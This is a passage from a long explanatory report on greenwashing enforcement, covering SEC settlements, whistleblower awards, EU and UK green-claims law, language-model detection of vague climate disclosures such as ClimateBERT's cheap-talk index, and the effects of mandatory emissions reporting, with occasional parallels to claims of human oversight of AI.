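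The American firms all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge tested the evidence. Settlements are quicker, but a judgment clarifies the law for other firms. After the Active Super case, for example, an Australian fund that falsely claims to exclude certain investments can't easily defend itself by saying that it held the shares through another manager's fund.

### Enforcement after the task force

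The SEC set up a Climate and ESG Task Force in March 2021, and the task force's head spoke for the agency when the BNY Mellon, Goldman Sachs and DWS settlements were announced. The agency had disbanded the task force by the time of the WisdomTree settlement in October 2024. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, SEC staff said this was not a change of approach, and the firm saw the WisdomTree case as a sign of continuity. After the Invesco settlement, another law firm, Crowell & Moring, published *SEC ESG Enforcement Is Still Alive*.

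The two settlements are weak evidence for that. Both concerned conduct that had ended by late 2022, so they show that the SEC finished old cases, but not that it was opening new ones. They also predate the change of administration in January 2025. The 2025 penalties described here came from Frankfurt prosecutors and the Australian court. The SEC issued another decision connected with DWS in April 2026, but it was about whether to pay Fixler.

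### How the authorities found out

Fixler's allegations set off the DWS investigations. The SEC (2022) says an examination by its own staff led to the BNY Mellon investigation. Another examination prompted WisdomTree to rewrite its prospectuses two years before the penalty. Vanguard reported itself. In its documents on Goldman Sachs, the SEC doesn't say what prompted the case.

People inside the firms often knew about the problems much earlier. DWS's ESG team had the figures of 54% and 21%, Invesco's index fund managers had objected to the classification, and WisdomTree had seen a report in September 2020 showing that its funds held companies involved in fossil fuels. An outsider could have discovered WisdomTree's problem by looking up what the companies in its funds did, but could not have counted Goldman's questionnaires. The authorities depend on insiders or on the power to demand records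 when they check claims about an internal process, including human review of AI decisions.

The SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. On DWS's $19 million, that would have been $1.9 million to $5.7 million. But SEC staff recommended rejecting Fixler's claim in November 2024, and she contested the recommendation, according to the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026). The agency rejected her claim in April 2026. Wanamaker (2026) reported in *Media-First Deutsche Bank Whistleblower Denied SEC Award* that she had spent two years and more than 100 hours helping the investigation, but the SEC decided that her help was not "voluntary". The programme's rules generally require whistleblowers to come forward before the agency asks them for information.

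The rule is meant to keep the SEC from paying for answers it could have demanded anyway. In this case, however, it ruled out an award for the person whose public allegations had started the affair. Future whistleblowers may therefore contact the SEC before a newspaper, or decide that speaking up isn't worth losing their job.

Total awards also fell, from $255 million in the 2024 fiscal year to about $60 million in 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. The programme may not be shrinking, though, because the SEC estimated that it would probably owe at least another $218 million.

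### Are the penalties large enough?

The penalties look very different when compared with the assets involved. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that every manager charged an annual fee of 0.5%.

| Manager | Penalty | Assets concerned | Penalty as share of assets | Time to earn it in fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWS (US case) | $19 million | About $70 billion | 0.03% | 20 days |
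| BNY Mellon | $1.5 million | $5.3 billion | 0.03% | 21 days |
| Goldman Sachs | $4 million | $238 million | 1.7% | 3.4 years |
| WisdomTree | $4 million | $119 million | 3.4% | 6.7 years |

The DWS figure covers all its American mutual funds and retail accounts except those dedicated to ESG, so it may include some that DWS didn't sell as "ESG integrated". The WisdomTree figure is an average from InvestmentNews' *WisdomTree Wells Notice could center on ESG representations* (2024). Relative to assets, WisdomTree paid over 100 times as much as DWS. Such penalties could discourage a firm from making false claims about a small fund, but would probably do little to discourage false claims about its whole business.

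A penalty deters a firm that thinks only about money if

*chance of being caught × cost of being caught > profit from the claim*.

If DWS's claims had attracted 1% of the $70 billion and kept it for three years, an annual fee of 0.5% would have brought in $10.5 million. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected cost of a $19 million penalty would be $4.75 million. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 55% for the expected penalty to outweigh the extra fees.

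DWS's shares also fell 13.7% in a day on news of the investigations, according to Investment Week's *DWS rejects greenwashing allegations after SEC and BaFin launch probes*. For a company worth billions of euros, that is a far larger loss than both fines together. DWS had already set money aside for the Frankfurt fine and said it would have no effect on its quarterly results. But investors sold the shares before any authority had found any wrongdoing, and an innocent company might have suffered a similar fall. This kind of deterrence also depends on publicity. DeSmog's *WisdomTree Hit with $4 Million Penalty for Misleading Investors* (2024) called that settlement "little-noticed", although it was the first time the SEC had penalised an American fund simply for falsely marketing itself as fossil-free.

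Customers may have cared less about the allegations than shareholders did. DWS took in a record €48 billion of net new money in 2021, the year Fixler went public, and ESG products accounted for 40% of it. But most of that year had passed before the allegations appeared, and an annual total can't show how much DWS would have attracted without them.

### Saying less

Penalties may also lead firms to say less about sustainability, which is often called greenhushing. Several of these firms did say less. DWS stopped using the "ESG integrated" label by mid-2022, and Invesco has published no firm-wide percentage since late that year. After its examination, WisdomTree limited its definition of fossil fuel activities to Arctic oil and gas, oil sands and thermal coal, which matched the data it had been buying. It closed the funds in February 2024.

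All of these changes came before the penalties, so they were probably responses to scrutiny or weaker demand for ESG products. Investors lost little useful information, because Invesco's percentage had been misleading and WisdomTree's narrower definition described more accurately what they were buying. Greenhushing does more harm when an honest firm withdraws a true and specific statement because its lawyers see only risk in it. Penalties for false statements can't prevent that, but a duty to publish the information could.

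Firms might also stop checking their own claims, because the results can be used against them. Some of the best evidence against DWS came from its own review of research notes. The SEC's rule on procedures partly removes this incentive by making the failure to check a violation too. If an authority penalised companies for false claims of human oversight without also requiring them to test that oversight, they would have a reason not to find out how often their reviewers miss mistakes.

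## Laws that require evidence for environmental claims

The cases against DWS depended on its internal records. A law can make false claims easier to challenge in three ways. It can ban a type of claim outright, as the EU has done for some types of environmental claim. It can require approval before a company publishes a claim, an approach the EU has abandoned for environmental claims. It can also require the company to produce its evidence when an authority asks, which is the UK's main approach.

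The EU's efforts followed a 2020 study for the European Commission that judged 53% of 150 environmental claims vague, misleading or unfounded. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, was still citing that result when the new law took effect, in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*. It added that almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels had very weak verification or none. The law has applied for only ten weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether claims have improved. Finding out would require repeating the 2020 study with the same definitions of "vague" and "unfounded".

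### Banning the claim

*Directive (EU) 2024/825* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) adds several kinds of environmental claim to the EU's list of sales practices that are always illegal. Its rules took effect on 27 September 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*).

A company can no longer make a generic claim such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". To do so, it must meet the standard of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent, or reach the top grade under another EU law, such as class A for energy efficiency. The performance must also be relevant to the claim, so a company can't call a product "biodegradable" based on an ecolabel whose criteria don't cover biodegradability.

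The company can avoid this ban by explaining the claim on the same packet or in the same advert. For example, it can make the generic claim "climate-friendly packaging" specific by stating that all the energy used to make the packaging was renewable. That statement has to be true, because the older rules against misleading consumers still apply to specific claims.

Sustainability labels must now come from a public authority or a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, and the body that monitors compliance must be independent of both the company and the scheme's owner.

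The strictest rule bars companies from using offsets to claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate. A company can still advertise that it pays for carbon credits, as long as the advertising isn't misleading. The ban covers only claims about products, so a claim that a whole company is climate neutral falls under the directive's other rules.

Separate requirements apply to promises about the future, such as climate neutrality by 2040. A company that advertises one needs a detailed, realistic public plan with measurable targets and funding. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

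A breach of the outright bans is fairly easy to prove, because an authority or competitor just has to show that the words appeared. The company then has to show that an exception applies. Nobody checks the claim beforehand. In Germany, competitors and associations with a right to sue do much of the enforcement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *New German rules on “green” advertising*. A company that breaks the rules there may have to pay for a formal warning, and may also face a court order to stop and a claim for damages, according to MTR Legal's *Climate-neutral advertising requires clear and comprehensible information*. When an infringement affects several EU countries and their authorities act together, EU law requires the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

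The directive covers only what businesses tell consumers, as the trade association European Outdoor Group notes in its summary of the Commission's guidance. A similar law on AI would miss many claims of human oversight, because AI developers often make them to business customers such as hospitals and banks.

### Approval before publication

The directive restricts what companies can say but doesn't set out how to prove a specific claim. The Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023 to fill that gap. The European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* describes how the proposed law would have worked.

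A company that wanted to advertise a bottle as "made with 40% less plastic", for instance, would first have had to assess the claim using recognised scientific evidence. The assessment would have had to cover the bottle's whole life cycle, whether the law already required the reduction, and whether using less plastic made something else significantly worse. An accredited independent body would then have had to check the assessment before the company could print the claim. Under the Commission's draft, the maximum fine for a breach had to be at least 4% of annual turnover.

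Parliament approved its version in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65. The member states agreed on theirs in June, adding a simpler procedure that would have let some less complex claims skip outside verification. Negotiations between the two began in January 2025.

On 18 June 2025, the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposed Green Claims Directive. It called the directive's procedures "overly complex", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025). Two days later the Commission said it intended to do so. It then clarified that it would withdraw the proposal only if the member states insisted on covering 30 million micro-enterprises, which the Commission's draft had exempted from some requirements. Poland, which was negotiating for the member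 states, suspended the talks, and Italy withdrew its support on 23 June, according to Hogan Lovells' *On hold EU pulls the plug on Green Claims Directive*.

The proposal then remained unresolved for more than a year. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, said on 25 June that the Commission had not officially withdrawn it, and Denmark tried to revive it after taking over the negotiations from Poland, according to Linklaters' *EU sustainability initiatives in the Commission 2026 work programme*. On 4 November 2026, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2027 work programme. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) counts 18 withdrawn proposals.

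Gros (2026) wrote in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies would be unable to make unfounded claims but would also have "no clear way of proving they're true". This criticism is fair for many specific claims. For example, a sunscreen maker needs evidence before it says that its product doesn't harm coral reefs, but the surviving directive doesn't specify which tests to run or how many species of coral to test.

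### Evidence on demand

In the UK, a company can usually publish an environmental claim without prior approval, but it must be able to support the claim if challenged. Three bodies enforce versions of this rule.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out its interpretation of consumer law in the Green Claims Code in 2021. Under the code, companies should make accurate, clear claims, leave out nothing important, consider the product's full life cycle, and hold up-to-date evidence. The CMA began investigating the fashion sellers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda in July 2022, and in March 2024 they signed undertakings about their green claims without paying a fine. The CMA had to go to court to enforce consumer law until April 2025, when it gained the power to decide for itself that a company broke the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

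The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, requires advertisers to have documentary evidence before an advert appears. When it receives a complaint, it asks for that evidence and judges whether it is good enough. In 2020 it ruled against Ryanair's claim to be a low-emissions airline, partly because the airline relied on a ranking from 2011. In 2022 it ruled against HSBC posters about the bank's green finance and tree planting because the posters left out the bank's financing of companies with high emissions, though their figures weren't false. The ASA can therefore act against claims that are true but selective. It can't impose fines, so a company that loses mainly suffers bad publicity and the cost of a new advert.

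Since May 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied an anti-greenwashing rule to all the firms it authorises. The firms' sustainability claims must match the product and be fair, clear and not misleading, and the FCA's guidance says that firms should be able to substantiate them. The FCA can impose unlimited fines.

The size of the fine matters more here than under prior approval, because most claims will never be checked. Suppose a company with a turnover of £500 million expects to make £1 million from a false claim. The CMA could fine it up to £50 million. At that maximum, the claim would be unprofitable if the chance of being caught were above 2%. If the CMA typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed 20%.

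Checking claims afterwards is also slow. In November 2023, the European consumer organisation BEUC complained about how Coca-Cola, Nestlé and Danone described the recyclability of their water bottles. BEUC's *Danone, Nestlé and Coca-Cola commit to address greenwashing* reports that all three eventually agreed to make changes, Danone last. In the meantime, shoppers could still see the disputed labels.

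### "Climate neutral" under each design

In February 2021, the German sweet maker Katjes advertised in a food industry magazine that it had made all its products "climate-neutrally" since the start of the year. DW's *German court rules against 'climate neutral' fruit gum ad* (2024) explains that production still caused emissions, which Katjes offset by supporting climate projects. The advert didn't say this, but a QR code led to the website of ClimatePartner, which had certified the claim. An association that polices unfair competition sued Katjes.

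Katjes won in the first court and on appeal. *The "klimaneutral" decision of the German Federal Court of Justice* (Kutschke and Lersch, 2024) explains that the first court thought the magazine's expert readers would know that "climate neutral" could involve offsets, and the appeal court thought ordinary consumers would know it too. The appeal court considered the method of achieving climate neutrality essential information, but held that the QR code was enough because the advert had limited space. *Unique selling point oder leere Floskel* (Geschonneck, 2024) describes how other German courts had disagreed, with one holding that the method wasn't essential information and another requiring it in the advert itself.

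The Federal Court of Justice ruled against Katjes on 27 June 2024. It reasoned that "climate neutral" can mean either avoiding emissions or offsetting them, and that the two are not equivalent. A company that uses an ambiguous environmental term must therefore explain which meaning it intends in the advert itself, and an explanation on a website is not enough.

The court did not decide whether Katjes's offsets had saved any carbon, because it didn't need to. Under its ruling, a company could probably have kept the phrase by adding "through offsetting" in clear type, but readers would still not have known whether the credits were any good.

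Suppose a sweet maker emits 10,000 tonnes a year, buys 10,000 credits and calls its sweets "climate neutral". If its credits were typical of those Probst and colleagues studied, they would represent less than 1,600 tonnes of real emission reductions. The three designs would treat the claim as follows.

| | Ban (EU directive) | Prior approval (withdrawn EU proposal) | Evidence on demand (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
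| Burden of proof | The challenger shows that the claim rests on offsets | The company proves the claim before publishing it | The company holds evidence and produces it when challenged |
| Who checks | Authorities, competitors and associations, afterwards | An accredited body, beforehand | The CMA, ASA or FCA, afterwards |
| Cost of a breach | A court order, legal costs or damages, and sometimes a fine | A fine, with a maximum of at least 4% of turnover | From a withdrawn advert (ASA) to 10% of turnover (CMA) or an unlimited fine (FCA) |
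| "Climate neutral" sweets | Illegal, however good the credits are | Depends on whether the verifier accepts credits at face value | Depends on whether the regulator accepts credits at face value |

The last column is a little harsher in practice than it looks, because the ASA's guidance tells advertisers to avoid unqualified "carbon neutral" claims and explain any offsetting. If a company explains its offsetting and produces certificates for 10,000 tonnes, the regulator must still decide whether they prove that the tonnes were saved. A verifier under the EU proposal would have faced the same question. The proposal's requirement to report offsets transparently would not have corrected an inflated forest baseline, and neither would the method Parliament wanted for deciding which emissions a company could not yet avoid and might offset.

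The ban avoids the question because the sweet maker would be breaking the law even if every credit were perfect. This may be unfair to a company with excellent credits, but it is much cheaper than investigating forests in Peru. It may also push companies to cut their own emissions. ClimatePartner was already phasing out its "climate neutral" label when the court ruled, and it said that day that users of the replacement had to show they were reducing emissions in their own supply chains (ClimatePartner, 2024).

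### Cost and silence

The main objection to strict rules is that they cost small firms too much. If evidence and verification for one claim cost €8,000, a soap maker that sells 4,000 bars would pay €2 a bar, while a multinational that sells 40 million would pay a fiftieth of a cent. WKÖ (2026), the Austrian chamber of commerce, welcomed the end of the Green Claims proposal for this reason. It also objected to the waiting times and argued that companies would have stopped making claims or taken products off the shelves. The Commission hadn't assessed the proposal's costs separately, but had relied on the impact assessment for the earlier directive (Council of the EU, 2024).

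The smallest firms faced a real cost, but this could be fixed. The Commission's draft offered partial exemptions and help with money and training, and the member states' version let simpler claims skip verification. Small firms with better products also lose when a large competitor can print "eco-friendly" at no cost, and WKÖ itself accepts that false claims distort competition. After the Commission's announcement in 2025, a commentator quoted by Out-Law News warned that withdrawing the proposal could "embolden less scrupulous traders".

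The argument about silence applies more to prior approval than to the ban. Under the ban, a company that has cut its factory's emissions by 30% can still publish that figure. If it had to pay a verifier and wait for an answer first, it might choose not to publish it.

### An agreed test of truth

A ban requires the least knowledge of the facts. Legislators have to choose which words to ban, anticipate substitutes, and rely on someone to look for breaches. The EU directive bans "similar statements" as well as its listed examples, which makes evasion harder but leaves companies unsure about borderline terms. The European Commission has published answers to common questions, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle those questions. The exceptions to the ban work only where a reliable standard already exists, such as the EU Ecolabel.

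A rule that companies must produce evidence on demand needs a regulator with enough staff to check a reasonable share of claims, and penalties large enough to make up for the claims it never checks. It also needs some standard for how much evidence is enough. The regulator can develop this standard case by case, as the ASA does, and correct its mistakes as it goes, but companies then have to accept some uncertainty about what is required.

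Prior approval is the most demanding approach because somebody has to judge every claim before publication. It needs enough competent, independent verifiers to avoid long queues and, above all, an agreed method for telling true claims from false ones. Without such a method, verifiers would either block claims they couldn't assess or approve whatever followed the accepted procedure, as auditors did with forest credits.

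Lawmakers could now apply a ban modelled on the EU directive to claims that humans oversee AI. It could prohibit a company from using the phrase "human oversight" unless it says in the same place which decisions people review, what they see and whether they can change the outcome. Regulators could also ask for evidence for those details. Requiring prior approval of such claims would be premature until there is an accepted way to measure how many of the AI system's mistakes the reviewers catch.

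## Detecting empty statements in climate reports by text analysis

A regulator that can demand evidence for any claim still has to choose which claims to question. Annual reports often run to hundreds of pages, and no regulator has the staff to search thousands of them for hollow promises. Researchers have therefore trained language models to sort the text automatically. These models can measure how vaguely a company writes about the climate, but they cannot determine whether its statements are true.

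### The cheap-talk index

Cheap talk means statements that cost nothing to make and commit the speaker to nothing checkable. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured it in companies' annual reports. Their method splits each report into paragraphs and keeps those about the climate. It then labels each remaining paragraph as a commitment or not, and as specific or not. Commitments include actions that a company says it has already taken, as well as targets for the future. A specific paragraph gives clear, tangible details about the company itself. The last step is to count:

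*cheap-talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments*.

An invented report with seven very short paragraphs shows how this works.

| Paragraph | About the climate? | Commitment? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 4% to €2.1 billion. | No | | |
| As the climate warms, floods could close our Rotterdam plant more often. | Yes | No | Yes |
| We are committed to a low-carbon future. | Yes | Yes | No |
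| We will cut our factories' emissions by 40% between 2020 and 2030. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| We work with suppliers to reduce our carbon footprint. | Yes | Yes | No |
| In March we replaced the gas boilers in Lyon with heat pumps. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| We aim to be a climate leader in our industry. | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the report's five commitments are non-specific, so its index is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The flood warning is specific, but it doesn't count because it isn't a commitment.

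The index does not measure how much a company promises. If this company deleted its three vague paragraphs, its index would fall to 0 without any change in its plans. A company that makes no climate commitments has no index.

### How people's labels trained ClimateBERT

Bingler and colleagues had 14,584 annual reports, too many to label by hand, so they used ClimateBERT, a language model that Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (*ClimateBert*, 2021) had trained for climate-related text. It is much smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and researchers use it to sort text into categories rather than to write it.

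Webersinke and colleagues started with a compact general language model that had been trained on ordinary English by predicting hidden words. They trained it further in the same way on about two million paragraphs from climate news, research abstracts and company reports. Finally, they trained it on paragraphs that people had labelled, so that its labels would resemble theirs. At least four experts labelled each of the 1,220 examples used to train it to recognise paragraphs about the climate, and the researchers discussed the borderline cases.

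The finished model therefore imitates its labellers' judgement of wording. Nobody told it which companies had kept their promises.

### Which parts of the TCFD framework companies filled in

An earlier study, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022), used a version of ClimateBERT to examine which subjects companies chose to write about. In 2017, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published four categories of voluntary recommendations on what companies should tell investors about climate risk. Two of these, governance and risk management, cover a company's structures and procedures, such as which committee discusses the climate. The other two, strategy and "metrics and targets", cover what the risks are, how large they are and what the company plans to do.

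The researchers examined six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that publicly supported the TCFD. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of text giving the information the TCFD recommends rose by only about 1.9 percentage points, according to a summary by Bingler, Kraus and Leippold. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote especially little about strategy, metrics and targets, the categories investors most need to judge a company's exposure. The researchers called this cherry-picking, or reporting favourable or harmless items and leaving out the ones that matter.

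The TCFD had estimated an increase of 6 percentage points. It also counted companies that didn't support it, and recorded only whether a company disclosed each item. Adding one sentence on a neglected subject changes a "no" to a "yes" but barely changes the share of text on that subject.

Share of text can be a misleading measure, though, because a table of emissions can be more useful than ten pages about committees and takes up much less room. The study also can't show what difference supporting the TCFD made, because every company in the sample supported it. French companies wrote noticeably more about strategy, metrics and targets. The researchers credit a French law that made climate reporting mandatory for large financial institutions, but a difference in one country is weak evidence that the law caused it.

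### Cheap talk, investors, emissions and bad press

The 2024 study covered 1,543 companies in the MSCI World share index from 2010 to 2020. In an article for investors, Bingler and colleagues reported that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over that decade, while non-specific commitments increased by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Financial companies' commitments grew by more than 150%.

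The researchers then compared companies involved in three initiatives with those that weren't. Slides by Bingler and colleagues on an earlier version of the study give the differences after allowing for country, sector, year and company finances. TCFD supporters had an index about 0.04 higher than other companies. Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that presses large emitters to act, had an index about 0.04 lower. Companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative were no different from the rest.

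These are correlations. The calculations compared different companies rather than following each one before and after it joined an initiative, so TCFD supporters may already have written vaguely before they joined. The link between TCFD support and cheap talk was weaker from 2017 on, when the recommendations existed. Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022) wrote in the working paper that initiatives using engagement "effectively reduce cheap talk", but in the published abstract they wrote more cautiously that engagement "is associated with less cheap talk".

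*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) came closer to testing cause and effect. Climate Action 100+ chose its first 100 companies mechanically, by estimated emissions, and later added 61 at its own discretion. Hastreiter used ClimateBERT to measure how much 425 companies wrote about the climate before and after the coalition's launch, and compared targeted companies with similar untargeted ones. The difference was 0.17 percentage points of the text, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

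Hastreiter measured the amount of climate text, not its vagueness, so this doesn't directly contradict the 2024 study. But the coalition's effect on companies' long-term emissions targets came mainly from the companies it had picked at its discretion, and investors may have picked ones that were already willing to act. The same selection could explain why targeted companies had less cheap talk.

The evidence linking cheap talk to rising emissions is mixed. The slides show no significant relationship between the index and changes in emissions over the whole decade, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more. That total includes emissions by suppliers and customers, which are often rough estimates. For companies' own emissions and those from the energy they bought, the relationship was significant in only one of two calculations. The calculations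 also matched each year's index with the same year's change in emissions, so they don't show that vague promises came before the increases.

Companies with more negative environmental news wrote more vaguely, and companies that wrote more vaguely had slightly more negative news the following year. A company may use vague promises to repair its reputation after bad press, or poor management may cause both the vagueness and the bad press.

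### How accurate are the labels?

*Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 works on the subject and collects their accuracy figures. Most are F1 scores, which combine how many of the paragraphs a model assigns to a category belong there with how many of the category's paragraphs it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Question about a paragraph | ClimateBERT | Alternative |
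|---|---|---|
| Is it about the climate? | 99.1 | 98.6 (a general model without the climate training) |
| Is it an environmental claim? | 83.8 | 70.9 (a simple statistical classifier) |
| Is it a commitment or action? | 81 | 76 (a classifier that counts words) |
| Is it specific? | 77 | 75 (a classifier that counts words) |

The cheap-talk index depends on the last question, whether a statement is specific, and there ClimateBERT barely beat a method that counts words. This may be because the people who labelled the training examples often disagreed about what was specific. Their agreement scored 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

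Suppose the model gets one in five specificity labels wrong, in both directions. A company whose index should be 0.2 would get

*(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32*,

and one that should have 0.8 would get 0.68. Errors like these blur the differences between companies, but they wouldn't by themselves create a steady rise over ten years. The index is therefore more believable as an average of thousands of reports than as a verdict on one company. In the invented report above, a single wrong label would move the index by 0.2.

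Models give odd results even on the easy task of identifying climate-related text. Calamai and colleagues point out that ClimateBERT labels a sentence about producing ten million solar panels as climate-related, but not the same sentence about computers. For a company that makes solar panels, the first sentence is also an ordinary production figure. Other researchers tested similar models on tweets and found that swapping words or letters could change the label, so the models seem to rely heavily on particular words.

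All these scores measure agreement with people's judgement of wording. Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing, so nobody can say what share of proven cases a detector would catch. Only a few researchers have tried to check their signals against real events. In one study, companies with environmental violations published longer, more positive and less readable reports than companies with clean records. That is useful evidence, but a violation doesn't show that a company misled anyone, and companies with clean records can still exaggerate. Another team's detector gave a high greenwashing score to a tweet that only invited people to read about a company's low-carbon commitment.

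A proper test would need a collection of statements that a court or regulator had found misleading, alongside similar statements that had survived an investigation. Calamai and colleagues suggest drawing on the rulings of bodies such as the UK's Advertising Standards Authority. Relying on rulings would also reduce the risk that a company sues the researchers for defamation. The collection would still omit any case the authorities missed.

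### Linking claims to actions

Newer work tries to separate what a company says it has done from what it says it will do. *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced A3CG, a dataset of 2,004 statements by companies listed in Singapore. Sustainability researchers marked each subject a statement mentioned, such as cutting carbon emissions, and labelled the company's action on it as "implemented", "planning" or, if the wording was too vague to tell, "indeterminate". About a third of the 2,723 labels were "indeterminate".

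Ong and colleagues also tested models on subjects missing from their training examples, since a company can change the subject when one becomes awkward. Models trained on the A3CG dataset scored up to 71 on the broad subjects they were trained on, but the best averaged 47.5 on unfamiliar ones. The best general chatbot model scored 42.0. The chatbot models date from 2024, and today's would probably do better. But the label "implemented" only means that the company says it has acted, and Ong and colleagues don't present A3CG as a definitive test for greenwashing.

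*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) scores the reports of 828 US-listed companies for tone, commitment, specificity and the ambition of their targets, and links the scores to emissions. Fewer studies have examined whether the rest of a report supports its claims, according to *Detecting Greenwashing Hints in ESG Reports* (2025), and automatic fact-checking still struggles with claims this complicated.

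Researchers are now applying these methods to what companies say about AI. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used a language model to sort 26,279 passages about AI in the financial filings of large US companies. A passage counted as "operational" only if the company said it was already using AI for a particular purpose. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, but operational ones became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share of all AI passages fell from 25.8% to 13.5%.

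Karasan corrected the model's count using 1,000 checked passages. In a simpler version of the method, suppose a model labels 3,000 of 10,000 passages as operational. A person checks a random sample of 500 and finds that the model wrongly included 40 and missed 15. The model therefore overcounted by 25 in 500, or 500 in 10,000, so the corrected count is 2,500. Karasan's result still depends on the checker's judgement, and it doesn't show whether the companies used AI as they described. A similar count could show how often companies that mention human oversight say what their reviewers do.

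### Specific statements can be false

The cheap-talk index scores specific statements as better than vague ones, even when they are false. WisdomTree's promise to exclude fossil fuel companies "regardless of revenue measures" was specific but false. A company that bought inflated forest credits could also report an exact number of tonnes offset. The invented report would get the same score even if the heat pumps in Lyon didn't exist.

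A company can also lower its index honestly without doing anything useful. Suppose the invented company adds three true paragraphs about replacing 40 light bulbs, holding 14 meetings with suppliers about emissions, and planting six trees outside its head office. It now has eight commitments, and its index falls from 0.6 to 0.38. A language model could find such details and write them up in minutes. ClimateBERT is publicly available, so the company could run each draft through it before publishing. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what UK companies say about AI in their annual reports, cites a concern that generative AI can help write this kind of disclosure.

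Companies already adapt their wording to software. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words for algorithms to count as negative. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words, compared with words that only dictionaries for human readers class as negative. The list gave human readers no new reason to dislike the words on it, so companies were probably adapting to the machines.

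Bingler and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use ClimateBERT instead of a list of keywords, because companies can easily avoid particular words. But Cao writes in a summary of a later version of the study that companies also adjusted their tone after 2018, when BERT, the type of model ClimateBERT is based on, became available. The adjustment was stronger among companies that needed outside finance or had less reason to fear lawsuits.

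This evidence is about tone in financial filings, and companies may not yet be adjusting the specificity of their climate commitments in the same way. They would have more reason to start if investors or regulators began to reward a low index.

### Choosing where to inspect

A detector that is too unreliable to justify an accusation can still save an inspector a lot of time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 paragraphs are misleading, and that a detector sorts 90% of both the misleading and the harmless ones correctly, which no detector has been shown to do on real greenwashing. It would flag 45 misleading paragraphs and 95 harmless ones. The inspector could then read 140 paragraphs instead of 1,000, but most of the flags would be wrong. Calamai and colleagues give the same warning using F1 scores. A model that scores 90 when half the text belongs to the target category scores only 47 when 5% does.

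If a regulator publicly accused the companies behind all 140 flagged paragraphs of greenwashing, two thirds of its accusations would be wrong. But an inspector who investigated those paragraphs would find 45 of the 50 misleading ones, compared with about seven if the inspector chose 140 paragraphs at random.

The follow-up should depend on the wording. If a company makes vague promises, an inspector can ask which emissions it means, how much it will cut them and by when. If it gives specific figures, the inspector can ask for the invoices, meter readings or contracts behind them. It would also be sensible to pick some reports at random, including those with a low index, because companies that write for the detector will otherwise escape inspection.

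## What mandatory reporting changed in company conduct

Research on disclosure laws in the UK, the United States, China and the EU has found that in most cases companies behaved differently once they had to report, though some also moved pollution to places the law didn't cover. This is evidence against sceptics' suspicion that such laws usually produce more paperwork and no change in the factories.

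### Separating the law from everything else

Emissions that fall after a reporting law takes effect might have fallen anyway, because of a recession or cheaper gas. Researchers therefore compare companies that must report with companies that do not have to. Suppose the average emissions in each group, in thousands of tonnes, are as follows.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
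| Companies that must report | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Companies that need not | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The estimated effect of the law is the first change minus the second:

*(80 − 100) − (50 − 60) = −10*.

This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe whether that is true, just as nobody can observe a forest project's true baseline, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before the law.

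"Alike" can mean that, without the law, both groups' emissions would have fallen by the same amount or by the same percentage. The second group's emissions fell by a sixth. If the first group's would also have fallen by a sixth without the law, they would have reached about 83, and the law cut them by only about 3 more. Most of the emissions studies below compare percentage changes because their companies differ enormously in size.

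### Moving a figure to where people will see it

Since October 2013, UK law has required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others', and their profit margins didn't change significantly.

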